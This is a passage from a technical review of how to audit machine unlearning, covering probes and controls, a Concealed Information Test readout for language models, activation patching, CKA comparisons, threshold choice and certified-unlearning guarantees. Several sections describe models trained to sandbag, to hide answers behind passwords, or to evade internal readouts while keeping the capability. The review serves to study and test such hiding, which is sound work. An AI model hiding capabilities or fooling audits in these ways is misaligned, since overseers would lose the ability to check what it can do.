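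A probe is a detector with its own hits and false alarms. It gives a false alarm when it detects the target in a network that never learned it. This can easily happen because the auditor trains the probe on labelled examples. The network may supply only general features, such as colours and brushstrokes, and the probe can learn from the labels which combination of them indicates a Van Gogh.

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 without one of its ten classes. They then froze every layer except the last and trained a new last layer on 2% of the full dataset, including the missing class. The new layer is in effect a linear probe, and it reached up to 41% accuracy on the class that the frozen layers had never learned. On some unlearned networks the same procedure reached more than 82%,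 so it does find hidden targets, but an auditor has to compare the 82% with 41%, not with the 10% expected from guessing. A second test, an attack that tries to pick out the forgotten class from the network's activity, succeeded almost 100% of the time on the original network. It also succeeded 94.9% of the time on the network that had never learned the class, so a success rate that high doesn't prove that a class is still there.

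Probes can also miss information that is present. In the small autoencoder that Samanta and colleagues built, a linear probe was near chance at a point where a more flexible one still found the target. A probe can fail, too, if it reads the wrong layer or the wrong position in the text. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) trained a probe to read which of several answers a model recognises as correct, and tried it at every layer of the nine-billion-parameter language model gemma-2-9b. At layer 24 of 43, it picked the right answer 85% of the time. In the early layers it did no better than on questions the model couldn't answer, and in the last layers it fell back towards that level. Accuracy also depended on the position within the answer, at 85% on the last word piece and 53% on the first.

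### Controls for a probe

As a control, the auditor can assign labels to the inputs at random and train the same kind of probe on the same network activity. That activity contains no information about the random labels, so if the probe fits them nearly as well as the real ones, it is flexible enough to memorise its examples. Its success with the real labels is then weak evidence about the network.

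Random labels also correct for choosing the best of many layers. The best layer will score above chance even if there is nothing to find, just as the best of many recovery attempts does. Dingeto shuffles the labels many times, takes the best layer's score each time, and compares the best score from the real labels with those scores.

The test questions must also be new to the probe. Dingeto trained one model to hide its knowledge from the probe, and at first found that a fixed probe still read the right answer 68.1% of the time. But some of those questions were in the probe's training data. On questions that weren't, the figure was 36.7%, and Dingeto withdrew the earlier claim.

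Held-out items are a strong control for independent facts, as they are in retraining attacks, but a weaker one for a painter's style. A probe that has learned to recognize Van Goghs from general features will also recognize new ones, and it will do badly on random labels, so it passes both controls. For a target like a style, the auditor needs to compare it with the same probe trained on a model that never learned the style.

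When no such model exists, one can instead test the probe on items that the model never knew. Dingeto's baseline for these items is between 0.28 and 0.40, somewhat above the chance rate of 0.25. One likely reason is that Dingeto counts a question as known only if the model answers it correctly in every rotation of the options. A question that the model gets right in three rotations out of four therefore counts as unknown, although the model presumably knows something about the answer.

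A probe can also seem to detect what a model knows when it only detects the model's answer. If a model lies on questions with two options, the right answer is always the one it didn't give. A probe that only reversed the model's output scored 98.5%. Its score dropped to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on dishonest ones.

### A recognition test borrowed from lie detection

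Dingeto's own probe is based on the Concealed Information Test, a forensic method that dates back to 1959 work by the psychologist David Lykken. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime, such as the murder weapon, among plausible decoys. An innocent person should respond to all of them about equally, while a guilty person tends to respond more strongly to the true detail, whatever they say aloud.

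In the version for language models, the model reads a question with its candidate answers, and the auditor records the activity x_j at the last word piece of each answer j. From questions that the model is known to answer correctly, the auditor computes a direction

w = average over known questions of (x_correct − mean of x_wrong)

For a new question, each answer gets the score

r_j = x_j · w

and the answer with the highest score is the one the model recognises. Ten known questions are enough to fit w, and a direction fitted on one dataset works almost as well on others. The comparison stays within one question, so the readout is a forced-choice test and doesn't depend on how reluctant the model is to name the answer.

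Dingeto applied it to models that were hiding answers and to models that had gone through unlearning. (Circuit-breaking, in the table, is training that disrupts a model's internal activity on a topic.)

| Model | Right answer recognised | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to answer wrongly | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
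| Trained to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Password-locked | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| gemma-2-9b after RMU | 0.39 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RMU | 0.36 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after NPO | 0.38 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |

The fall from 0.85 to 0.39 in gemma-2-9b corresponds to a fall in d' from about 2.1 to 0.5 under the forced-choice formula for four options. The baseline of 0.35 corresponds to a d' of about 0.4. This appears to be the separation an audit needs, with high scores for hidden knowledge and near-baseline scores after unlearning.

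The signal also seems to influence the model's answers. When Dingeto added the direction w to the activity at a wrong answer, gemma-2-9b chose that answer 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions and 0% for a direction that favoured the answer's letter. Dingeto doesn't claim, however, that the model needs this direction to answer.

Without an answer key, an auditor can compare the highest score with the score of the answer the model gave. A large gap suggests that the model represents one answer as correct but outputs another. This gap separated hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.89 in the password-locked model and 0.85 in the circuit-broken one. A detector that used only the output probabilities did about as well (0.85 and 0.86), because both models gave their wrong answers with low confidence. In a separate test on gemma-2-9b, the output detector's AUC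 fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the wrong answers became more confident, while the internal detector's AUC stayed near 0.95.

The readout works less well without a list of options. On open trivia questions, Dingeto sampled answers from the model and used them as candidates. In a model trained to underperform, the readout picked the correct answer 74% of the time, but a predictor given only the text was right 68% of the time.

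### What a low recognition score leaves open

Not every unlearned model reached the baseline. In zephyr-7b-beta, recognition of biology answers fell from 0.91 to 0.46 after RMU and to 0.51 after NPO. Dingeto calls the NPO drop partial. The RMU result for gemma-2-9b is also less exact than it looks, since its confidence interval runs from 0.30 to 0.49.

When Dingeto used RMU to remove only cybersecurity, recognition in that subject fell to 0.34, below the baseline of 0.42. But biology also fell, from 0.91 to 0.68, and chemistry from 0.76 to 0.51, although neither was a target. The edit may have destroyed some biology and chemistry knowledge, or it may have disturbed the activity that the readout relies on. The second explanation is plausible because RMU works by disturbing activity. A positive control in the same analysis scored 0.751, so the readout hadn't stopped working altogether. Even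 so, the model's weights may still hold knowledge that no longer reaches the point where the readout is taken.

Dingeto shows that training can hide a capability from readings taken inside a model. One model was trained to answer correctly when a trigger was present, to answer wrongly otherwise, and to push the recognition signal to zero when it answered wrongly. With enough weight on the third goal, recognition without the trigger fell to 0.34, against a baseline of 0.31, while the model still got 71% right with the trigger. A stronger linear probe and a nonlinear one that read several layers found nothing either. The model's answers without the trigger still revealed the capability, because only 11% were right and guessing would give 25%.

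So a model can reach the baseline with its capability intact. Dingeto limits the method to models that nobody has trained to evade it, but a developer could do this training by accident, because any unlearning method that acts on internal activity also trains the model, to some degree, against readings of that activity.

The study also had no control model trained from the start without the material. The password-locked and trained models certainly held the answers, so they are good evidence about the readout's hit rate. The unlearned models can't be used to measure its false-alarm rate, because the study was testing whether they had lost the answers. Dingeto also notes that the clean result for a single subject comes from one RMU run, because the unlearned models made by others had forgotten too much.

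### Studies that find something left over

Several other studies look inside unlearned models and conclude that information remains. They don't all look for the same thing.

*Membership in the forget set.* *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* trains one linear probe on the original model's final layer and another on the edited model's. Both must predict whether a text belongs to the forget set, and training pushes them to give the same predictions. The residual knowledge is the uncertainty about membership that the pair removes:

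residual = H(Y) − ½ [H(Y | original) + H(Y | edited)]

where Y is membership and H is uncertainty in bits, at most 1 for a yes/no question. On TOFU, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had a residual of 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, against 0.002 for a model retrained without the forget set. If half the texts come from the forget set and errors are equally common both ways, 0.41 bits means guessing right about 86% of the time, 0.08 bits about 67% and 0.002 bits about 53%. RMU's residual is small but still well above that of the retrained model.

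The probes detect whether a text was in the forget set, not whether the model can answer a question about it. If an edit caused the same unusual internal activity for every forget-set text, the probes could easily detect membership even if every fact had been removed.

*Activity that another model can use.* Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, take the edited model's activity at one layer, insert it into the original model at the places where the answer is about to appear, and let the original finish the computation. If the inserted activity lacks the fact, the right answer should become less probable. They do the same with activity from a model trained without the target, and compare the two drops in log-probability:

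share erased at a layer = drop with edited model / drop with never-learned model

They limit this to the range 0 to 1 and average it over layers, giving more weight to layers where the never-learned model causes a larger drop. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the never-learned model. A model trained on only half of the forget set scored 0.50, as it should.

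Their reading is one of the few with a measured error rate. They scored 30 models trained with the target and 30 trained without it, and the AUC for telling the groups apart was 0.971. The RMU model with the best overall marks scored 0.667, below the best cut-off of 0.77, which puts it on the "still there" side. But nobody had made the 30 models with the target hide it, so the AUC may well be lower for hidden targets. The best output-only measure, which unlearning can fool more easily, reached an AUC of 0.947 on the same models.

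Patching can find knowledge that a simpler method, the logit lens, misses. The logit lens passes activity from a middle layer straight to the model's output layer to see which word it makes most likely. For the answer "historical fiction", in a model trained to prefer replies such as "I don't know", the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.80 and patching gave 0.21. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to unlearning, which they say had shifted the activity into a form that the output layer can't decode directly but that the original model's remaining layers can still correct.

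This repair is also the method's weakness. *TULIP* (2026) objects that in earlier patching studies the receiving model had already learned the fact, or may have, so its later layers could complete the answer themselves. The receiving model in Lee and colleagues' test had also learned every fact. Their comparison with never-learned activity partly answers the objection, since the receiving model evidently can't repair that activity. But it might still repair activity that identifies the right author without containing the answer. *TULIP* instead inserts activity into a model that never learned the fact, so a correct answer can't come from the receiving model's own knowledge. It finds that from a certain layer onwards, such a model reads the fact out just as well.

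*Questions that pull in one direction.* Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, compare a model's activity on a question with its activity on the same question after replacing the identifying names. If the model knows the subject, they expect the differences to point the same way from question to question. They average the differences within ten batches of questions and compute

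fragmentation = 1 − mean squared cosine between the ten directions

which is 0 when the directions line up and close to 1 when they are at right angles. In ten models, questions about Harry Potter gave much lower fragmentation than TOFU questions about invented authors, by 0.69 on average. The best layers lay between 80% and 88% of the way through the network.

The perfect record is less impressive because the two sets of questions differ in more than whether the model knows the answers. The Harry Potter questions are all about one fictional world, while TOFU's are spread over different authors, so the names that drop out vary more in TOFU. Questions about Star Wars gave the same result as Harry Potter, but they have the same problem because they are also about a single world. A better control would be questions about a single invented world that no model has read about.

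Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models and attacked the resulting models. After gradient ascent, one model reproduced none of the forgotten text, yet its fragmentation had hardly changed. RMU changed the geometry more but didn't erase it. Whether the geometry predicts recovery depends on the attack. Attacks that put examples in the prompt recovered less from models with higher fragmentation (a rank correlation of −0.50). But attacks that steer the internal activity succeeded more on models that scored higher on a related measure of spread (+0.48). For attacks that search for a string of characters to add to the prompt, the sign of the correlation differed between measures and layers. An auditor therefore has to choose an attack before drawing a conclusion from these measures.

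*Distance from retrained classifiers.* Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten image classifiers without one CIFAR-10 class, to see how much never-learned models differ among themselves. For each pair of models they computed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities between pictures in one network with the pattern in another:

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

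X and Y are matrices of the two networks' activity, with one row per picture. On the forgotten class, pairs of retrained models scored between about 0.78 and 0.84. All seven unlearning methods fell outside the retrained range on this test, and almost all did on five related tests. An eleventh retrained model passed five of the six tests, and its result on the other was inconclusive. This is reassuring, but one model is weak evidence of how often the audit would flag models that never learned the class.

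Yong and colleagues also retrained four of the edited models on five pictures of the forgotten class until the models recognised 90% of the test pictures from that class.

| Model | CKA with retrained models | Epochs to 90% | Accuracy on other classes then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0.80 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) | 36–58% |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) | 77–78% |
| SSD | 0.60 | 25–35 (3 of 3) | 79–83% |
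| SCRUB | 0.52 | 4–5 (3 of 3) | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | never (0 of 3) | – |

POUR-D and SSD relearned the class faster than the retrained models, which suggests that they had kept some knowledge of it. SCRUB had probably come to give the forgotten label to everything, since it got every picture from the other classes wrong. Its apparent relearning, the fastest of all, would then reflect a lower criterion and is no evidence of recovered knowledge. Amnesiac was by far the least like a retrained model and never recovered, so a low CKA can mean that the edit damaged the model's internal activity. The original model, which still recognizes the class well, scored 0.58, higher than SCRUB.

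*The amount of information.* Jeon and colleagues' own measure, the Information Difference Index, estimates how much the activity at each layer reveals about whether a picture belongs to the forgotten class. Adding up over layers gives I, and

index = (I_edited − I_retrained) / (I_original − I_retrained)

The index is 1 if the edited network holds as much as the original and 0 if it holds no more than a retrained one. Subtracting I_retrained removes the false alarm that a plain probe would give. The need for the index was shown by retraining only the final layer of a classifier to imitate the original with the forgotten class removed. This edit took six seconds and beat five published methods on a standard test of whether an outsider can tell what was in the training data, but its index was exactly 1.

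### Why the verdicts differ

SCRUB is a good test case because two teams applied it to the same kind of network and the same dataset. Yong and colleagues flagged it on all six tests, but Jeon and colleagues gave it an index of −0.056, which means that the network treated with SCRUB held slightly less information about the class than a retrained network.

Both results can be right. Yong and colleagues' tests compare how the edited network and a retrained one arrange their activity, while the index measures how much the edited network's activity reveals about the class. Suppose an edit multiplies one feature by ten. The network loses no information, because dividing by ten restores the old value, so the index should stay the same. But the similarities between pictures change a great deal, and CKA changes with them because it ignores only rotations and uniform rescaling. The two teams may also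 have used different settings for SCRUB or removed different classes.

The arrangement matters if "gone" means a perfect match with a model that never learned the class. The index is a better test of whether the network can still recognise the class, and CKA is weak evidence of that. When Lee and colleagues used a version of CKA to tell language models trained with the target from models trained without it, the AUC was only 0.648.

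For language models, the widest disagreement is over RMU.

| Study | What it looks for | Where | Compared with | Result for RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dingeto | the right answer among the options | a middle layer | questions the model didn't know | 0.39 against 0.35 |
| *Information Decomposition* | membership in the forget set | the final layer | a retrained model | 0.08 bits against 0.002 |
| Lee and colleagues | activity from which the original model can give the answer | every layer that matters | a never-learned model | 0.667, where 0.77 counts as erased |
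| Peleg and colleagues | a shared direction across questions | the layer with the least spread | the unedited model | changed but not erased |

The difference in probes probably explains much of the gap between Dingeto's results and those of Lee and colleagues. Dingeto's readout is linear, and RMU is designed to scramble what a linear readout would use. In the patching test, all the later layers of an intact model act as the probe. These layers are nonlinear and already encode the answer, so patching is better at finding scrambled knowledge but also more likely to indicate knowledge that isn't there.

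The difference in data does not seem to explain why the results differ. Dingeto tested hazardous knowledge from the model's original training, whereas Lee and colleagues tested knowledge of TOFU's invented authors, which the model had learned in a brief fine-tuning. Knowledge learned in a brief fine-tuning should be easier to remove, so the difference in data ought to have pushed the results the other way.

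The strength of the edit is harder to rule out. RMU has adjustable settings, and stronger ones remove more and do more damage. Neither team ran the other's method on its own models. Running both methods on one RMU model, one password-locked model and one never-learned model would show whether the linear readout misses things or the patching test gives false positives.

### When relearning contradicts the reading

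Dingeto describes RMU and NPO as erasure, in the sense that no prompt, password or trigger brings the answers back. But Deeb and Roger found that retraining models edited with RMU brought back facts that the retraining hadn't included. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small course project, a Llama model with eight billion parameters scored 28.1% on WMDP's biology questions after RMU. Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems raised this to 69.5%, close to the original 73.2%. Mathematics problems don't teach biology, so most of what the model needed must still have been in the weights.

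The project's own checks are a reason for a little caution about the size of the recovery. In written answers after a different recovery method, only 40% of the newly correct choices came with reasoning that supported them. For the rest, the reasoning contradicted the choice or was unrelated to it.

Readings from activity and relearning tests measure different things, so their results don't conflict. A reading from activity shows what the current weights compute when the model is given a question. If RMU disrupts the computation at one layer, the later layers never receive anything they can use, and the answer doesn't appear in the activity even though those layers could still produce it. A small change to the weights can then restore the capability. Relearning shows that the model still has what it needs to compute the answer, even though the reading correctly shows that it currently doesn't.

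Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can bring knowledge back, but dividing methods into prompts and fine-tuning leaves out changes to a model's activity while it runs. In the same course project, removing a single direction from the RMU model's activity raised its score from 28.0% to 53.9% with no change to the weights, while removing random directions had no significant effect. Anyone who holds the weights can do this. A recognition score at the baseline is therefore useful evidence about a model that people can reach only through a developer's service, but weak evidence if the weights are public.

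### Traces of the edit

Some readings detect the edit rather than the targeted capability. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect whether a language model had gone through unlearning. The classifiers were right more than 90% of the time, even on prompts unrelated to the removed material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. Chen and colleagues add in a poster that, for the unlearning methods RMU and NPO, the traces are clearest in the activity just before the output layer.

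Such a trace means that the edited model differs from one that never learned the material, and it may be a privacy problem. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, warn that an outsider may be able to work out what a developer removed even when no query retrieves any of it. But neither the difference nor the privacy risk shows that the model still has the capability, because the trace would be there whether or not the knowledge had survived.

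To tell whether a reading detects a hidden capability or only traces of the edit, an auditor can apply the same unlearning method, with the same forget set, to a model that never learned the target capability. That model has the traces of the edit but not the capability. If the reading is as strong there as in the model under audit, it has detected the edit.

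## Choosing the threshold and stating the verdict

Probes, recovery attacks and counts of flagged pictures all give an auditor a score. To reach a verdict, the auditor has to choose a threshold for that score. The threshold determines how many models with a hidden target the audit catches and how many clean models it wrongly flags. A clean model is one that has lost the target or never had it.

### The threshold that costs least

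Suppose the scores of the two groups of models form normal curves of equal width, d' standard deviations apart, with zero halfway between the peaks. If the audit flags a share H of the models that hold the target and a share F of the clean ones, the average cost of its mistakes is

P(present) × (1 − H) × cost of a miss + P(gone) × F × cost of a false alarm

Raising the threshold c slightly adds misses in proportion to the height of the upper curve at c, and removes false alarms in proportion to the height of the lower one. The cost is lowest where the two effects cancel. At that point the upper curve is β times as high as the lower one, where

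ln β = ln[P(gone) / P(present)] + ln[cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

For these curves the ratio of the heights is e^(d'c), so

c = ln β / d'

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the same rule for human observers, and includes rewards for right answers as well as penalties for wrong ones. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* explains that when both errors carry the same penalty, only the first term is left and the threshold maximises the share of correct verdicts. Because the two terms add, raising the odds of a hidden target ninefold moves the threshold as far as raising the penalty for a miss ninefold.

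Suppose the odds are even and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Then ln β is −3.0. The table compares two audits with a policy of refusing every model without testing it. Losses are in units of one false alarm.

| Audit | Threshold c | Models with the target flagged | Clean models flagged | Average cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, refuse every model | – | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
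| d' = 1.5 | −2.00 | 99.7% | 89% | 0.48 |
| d' = 4 | −0.75 | 99.7% | 11% | 0.08 |

Both audits catch nearly every hidden target, but the weaker one does so by flagging almost everything. Compared with refusing every model untested, the weaker audit reduces the loss by less than 5%, and the stronger one reduces it by 83%.

The strength of the evidence explains the difference. A score of x multiplies the odds that the target is present by e^(d'x), and with these error penalties the auditor should clear a model only if the evidence for "gone" is at least 20 to 1. The average clean model scores −d'/2, which is evidence of about 3,000 to 1 when d' is 4 but only 3 to 1 when d' is 1.5, so a typical clean model can't pass at the lower value.

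Raising the weaker audit's threshold doesn't help. If it flags only 5% of clean models, it catches 44% of the models that hold the target, and a model that passes still has a 37% chance of holding it. A weak audit therefore can't usefully clear models at any threshold, because either almost no clean models pass or passing is only weak evidence that a model is clean. The auditor could return "undecided" whenever the evidence is weaker than 20 to 1 in either direction, but 89% of clean models would get that verdict with a d' of 1.5.

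Few published audits come near a d' of 4. The patching test by Lee and colleagues, one of the few audits with a measured error rate, had an AUC of 0.971. If the scores for the two groups are normally distributed with equal variance, that corresponds to a d' of 2.7. With the costs above, the test would then flag about 41% of clean models. Its d' may be even lower for deliberately hidden targets.

Even odds are probably too generous as well, since so many of the edits in earlier sections left the target in place. If nine in ten edited models still have it, the best threshold for the audit with a d' of 4 flags 24% of clean models, compared with 11% at even odds.

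When the two curves have different widths, the formula for c no longer applies, and the auditor has to compare the curves' heights directly. The best rule may then flag very low scores as well as very high ones. This can make sense because accuracy far below chance also suggests that a model has kept the answers.

### Fixing one error rate in advance

People who disagree about costs and odds can still agree on an acceptable rate for one kind of error. The usual choice is the false-alarm rate, which an auditor can fix by running the audit on never-learned models and placing the threshold at their highest score. One more model of the same kind is as likely as any of the others to have the highest score, so with n models its chance of a false alarm is

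1 / (n + 1)

This holds whatever the shape of the curves. A rate of 5% requires 19 never-learned models, and 1% requires 99. The ten retrained classifiers in the study by Yong and colleagues would give 9%. These rates are averages over many possible sets of models, so an auditor with an unlucky set of 19 could have a true rate of almost 15%.

The never-learned models used to set the threshold must be separate from any that the auditor used to choose a layer, a prompt or a detector. Otherwise the audit is already adapted to them, and new never-learned models will exceed the threshold more often than planned. If the auditor makes repeated tries on the model being audited, each never-learned model needs the same number.

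At a fixed false-alarm rate, the hit rate depends on d'. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, an audit with a d' of 4 catches 99% of hidden targets, compared with 44% for a d' of 1.5. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) note in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that recent research on membership inference (trying to determine whether a given record was in the training data) concentrates on the hit rate at a low false-alarm rate.

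Unlearning studies that use membership inference often report only one of the two rates. The benchmark *MUBox* scores an unlearning method by the share of forgotten examples that an attack classifies as unseen, with a higher share being better. An attack that classified everything as unseen would give every method a perfect score. To rule this out, a study also has to report how many of the retained training examples the attack recognises.

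Which error to fix first depends on who suffers from it.

| Occasion | Who bears a miss | Who bears a false alarm | Error to limit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | anyone harmed by misuse | the developer, through delay and more training | misses |
| Checking a deletion request | the person whose records still affect the model | the company, through needless retraining | false alarms, if requests are frequent |
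| Claiming that a capability is gone | everyone who relies on the claim | the developer, who withholds a true claim | misses |

A developer can't recall published weights. Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025) add in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that open models such as Stable Diffusion are widely distributed and hard to retrain from scratch. False alarms burden the developer, but most misses harm other people. If the developer also runs the audit, this is a reason to let someone else set the acceptable miss rate.

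A company might receive 1,000 deletion requests a year. Even if it removed every record properly, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would lead it to retrain about 50 times unnecessarily. Missing a record that remains in the model usually affects fewer people than missing a hazardous skill in a public model, although it can matter a great deal to the person who made the request.

An auditor testing a safety claim should start by assuming the target is present, and accept the claim only if few models with a hidden target would have passed. The auditor should therefore set the threshold using models with planted targets, because models that never learned the target can't show how often a hidden one goes undetected.

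Whichever rate the auditor sets first, the verdict should include both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, along with the auditor's access and budget. A verdict with hypothetical numbers might read: "With full access to the weights and two days of computing, the audit did not flag this model. At the same threshold, it flags 98 of 100 models with a planted target and 5 of 100 never-learned models." A pass then divides the odds that the target is present by 95/2, or about 48. A reader who began with a 50% chance that the target was present ends with 2%, and one who began with 90% ends with 16%.

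### What it means to find nothing

An audit that never sees the target still leaves room for it. If each picture shows the target with probability p, the chance of seeing none in N independent pictures is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np). This chance falls to 5% when Np is 3.0, so after no detections in N pictures an auditor can say with 95% confidence that

p ≤ 3 / N

For 0 detections in 1,500 pictures, the limit is 0.2%. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* uses this limit for RECE's removal of golf balls, where the classifier flagged none of the 1,500 pictures. For its own repaired version of the UCE nudity edit, which had the same result, it gives a limit of 0.25%, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

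The limit applies to one detector. A second detector flagged two of 1,500 pictures from the repaired generator (0.13%). If a detector recognises only 40% of the pictures that contain the target and flags none of 1,500, the upper limit on the true share of such pictures is 0.5%.

The limit also applies to only one way of sampling. The share of nudity under SLD was 14.1% with one set of prompts and 85.5% with another, so a limit measured on the first set would have been a poor guide to the second. Even with the same prompts, 0.2% may not be small enough. A user who made 500 pictures at that rate would have a 63% chance of getting the target at least once. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million pictures without a detection.

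*Beyond Prompt Attacks* tries to estimate probabilities below this floor by pushing the generator towards the target, counting how often the target appears, and weighting each picture to correct for the push. On a small artificial diffusion model, where the true probabilities are known, it estimated a probability of about three in a billion for an event that never appeared in 200,000 ordinary samples. The paper doesn't show that the estimates are as accurate for Stable Diffusion, where its barrier values keep their order but not their scale.

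The 3/N rule also applies to audits, with models in place of pictures. To show that an audit misses at most 1% of hidden targets, an auditor needs about 300 planted models and no misses. Showing the 0.3% miss rate in the worked example would take 1,000 models. A perfect record on all 56 AuditBench models would at best show that the miss rate is no more than about 5%. The example's 99.7% hit rate therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curves far from their peaks, where nobody has the data to check it.

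### Showing that two models are equivalent

Researchers often report success when the edited model does not differ significantly from one that never learned the capability. But an ordinary significance test starts by assuming no difference, and a small dataset will usually provide too little evidence to reject that assumption.

Suppose an edited model gets 30 of 100 four-option questions right and a never-learned model gets 25. The difference is not significant (p = 0.43), but its 90% confidence interval runs from −5 to +15 percentage points. If the unedited model scored 60%, a 15-point advantage would be more than 40% of the gap between guessing and that score. An auditor who asked fewer questions would be even more likely to find no significant difference.

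An equivalence test assumes that the models differ until the data show otherwise. The auditor sets a margin in advance, the largest difference in scores that would not matter, and declares the models equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin in either direction. This is the same as running two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a larger difference in each direction. If both models really score 25% and the margin is five points, the auditor needs about 1,300 questions per model for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

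The same distinction applies when *Beyond Prompt Attacks* calls SLD's 85.5% "statistically indistinguishable" from the unedited generator's 88.2% without stating a margin. The difference has a standard error of 1.2 points and is significant in an ordinary two-sample test (p about 0.03), even though the two rates' confidence intervals overlap. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.7 to 4.7 points. SLD therefore reduces nudity a little. It is also equivalent to no edit if the margin is five points, but the data would not establish equivalence with a margin of three.

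The margin should reflect what someone could do with the remaining difference and how much never-learned models differ among themselves. Two such models trained with different random seeds won't score exactly alike, and a margin narrower than their usual gap would fail models that have lost the target. The margin also needs a limit below the never-learned score, since a score far below it may mean that the edited model can still identify the right answers and is avoiding them.

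### Guarantees that limit every audit

An equivalence test covers one measurement, such as accuracy on a set of questions. Formal definitions of unlearning instead set a limit that holds for every possible test.

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) gives a way to state this in terms of error rates. The paper is about differential privacy, which adds randomness to an analysis so that its result hardly reveals whether any one person's record was in the data. An observer sees the result and has to decide which of two datasets produced it. The trade-off function gives the lowest miss rate any observer can achieve at each false-alarm rate α. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best observer compares how probable the result is under each dataset.

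They then use a simple case as a yardstick. The observer receives one number and has to decide whether it came from a normal curve centred on 0 or from one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The trade-off function is

G_μ(α) = Φ(z(1 − α) − μ)

A procedure satisfies the guarantee with parameter μ if telling its two possible results apart is at least as hard as this. Every observer's miss rate, 1 − H, is then at least G_μ(F). Rearranging gives

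z(H) − z(F) ≤ μ

The left side is the formula for d', so no observer's d' can exceed μ. This holds even for observers with full access to the result, unlimited computing power and attacks nobody has invented yet.

Older guarantees use the pair (ε, δ) and limit the hit rate to e^ε F + δ, where F is the false-alarm rate. Gomez and colleagues show how loose a single pair can be. For one way of training an image classifier with added noise, the full trade-off function limits the hit rate to 61% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. A single (ε, δ) pair for the same training gives a limit of 99.95%. A hit rate of 61% at that false-alarm rate corresponds to a d' of about 1.56.

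Certified unlearning uses the same comparison, but between a retrained model and an edited one instead of between two datasets. It isn't enough for the edited model to be close to the retrained one. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, repeat an example in which a regression coefficient is exactly zero if one record was absent from the training data. An approximate deletion leaves the coefficient tiny but not zero, so anyone who sees it knows that the record was there.

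Random noise can cover such a gap. If two models' parameters differ by a distance r and both receive normal noise with standard deviation σ in every parameter, then

μ = r / σ

however many parameters there are. Without noise, σ is zero and even the smallest gap is perfectly detectable.

Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, apply this to models with about as many parameters as training records. Their method takes one Newton step from the trained model, using the slope and curvature of the loss on the remaining data to get close to the model that retraining would produce. They prove an upper limit on the gap that is left and add enough noise to reach the chosen μ. In their logistic regression simulations with up to 5,000 parameters, they mostly set μ to 0.75. An observer who accepts 5% false alarms would then recognise an edited model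 at most 19% of the time.

The proof holds only under narrow conditions. The loss must be convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, and the loss of a large neural network is not. The number of deleted records must also grow more slowly than the fourth root of the dataset's size, which is only about 32 for a million records. The retrained model in the comparison gets the same noise as the edited one, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a model retrained without noise.

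A company that handles deletion requests releases one model after another, and an observer can combine them. Kuang and Xia extend the guarantee to the whole series. If release t has the limit μ_t, the limit for the series is

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …)

so 25 releases with a limit of 0.2 each have a joint limit of 1. With fresh noise for every release, the variance needed to keep the joint limit fixed grows with the number of deletions. Kuang and Xia instead keep the old noise and add a little more each time. Successive models have similar errors, so the new noise only has to cover the change in the error, and in the worst case the total variance stays about as low as for a single release. They tested the method in simulations and on credit-default data. Their models are also far simpler than a language model, although they cite other work with guarantees for neural networks that developers fine-tune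 with added noise.

### Why a guarantee about data leaves the capability open

All these guarantees compare the edited model with one trained on the remaining data. A model may still learn much of the target from that data, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so μ can be zero while the capability is intact.

Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, point out that a language model can still reproduce a text after its developer has removed the source document, because other documents contain overlapping passages. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* describes a similar problem with a recruiting model that favoured men, where removing explicit references to gender failed because other details, such as attendance at a women's college, carried the same information. A deletion request removes a row from a data table, whereas removing what a model knows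 about gender means removing a column and everything in the other columns that would let the model infer gender.

Pandey and Kulkarni propose a definition for whole domains, such as toxic language. A developer deletes examples until the remaining data is easy to tell from the unwanted domain and hard to tell from the wanted one. In their Gaussian version, an ideal observer must reach a d' of at least α in the first comparison and at most ε in the second. If the domains are normal curves with the same spread and their centres are D apart, the triangle inequality gives

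α ≤ D + ε

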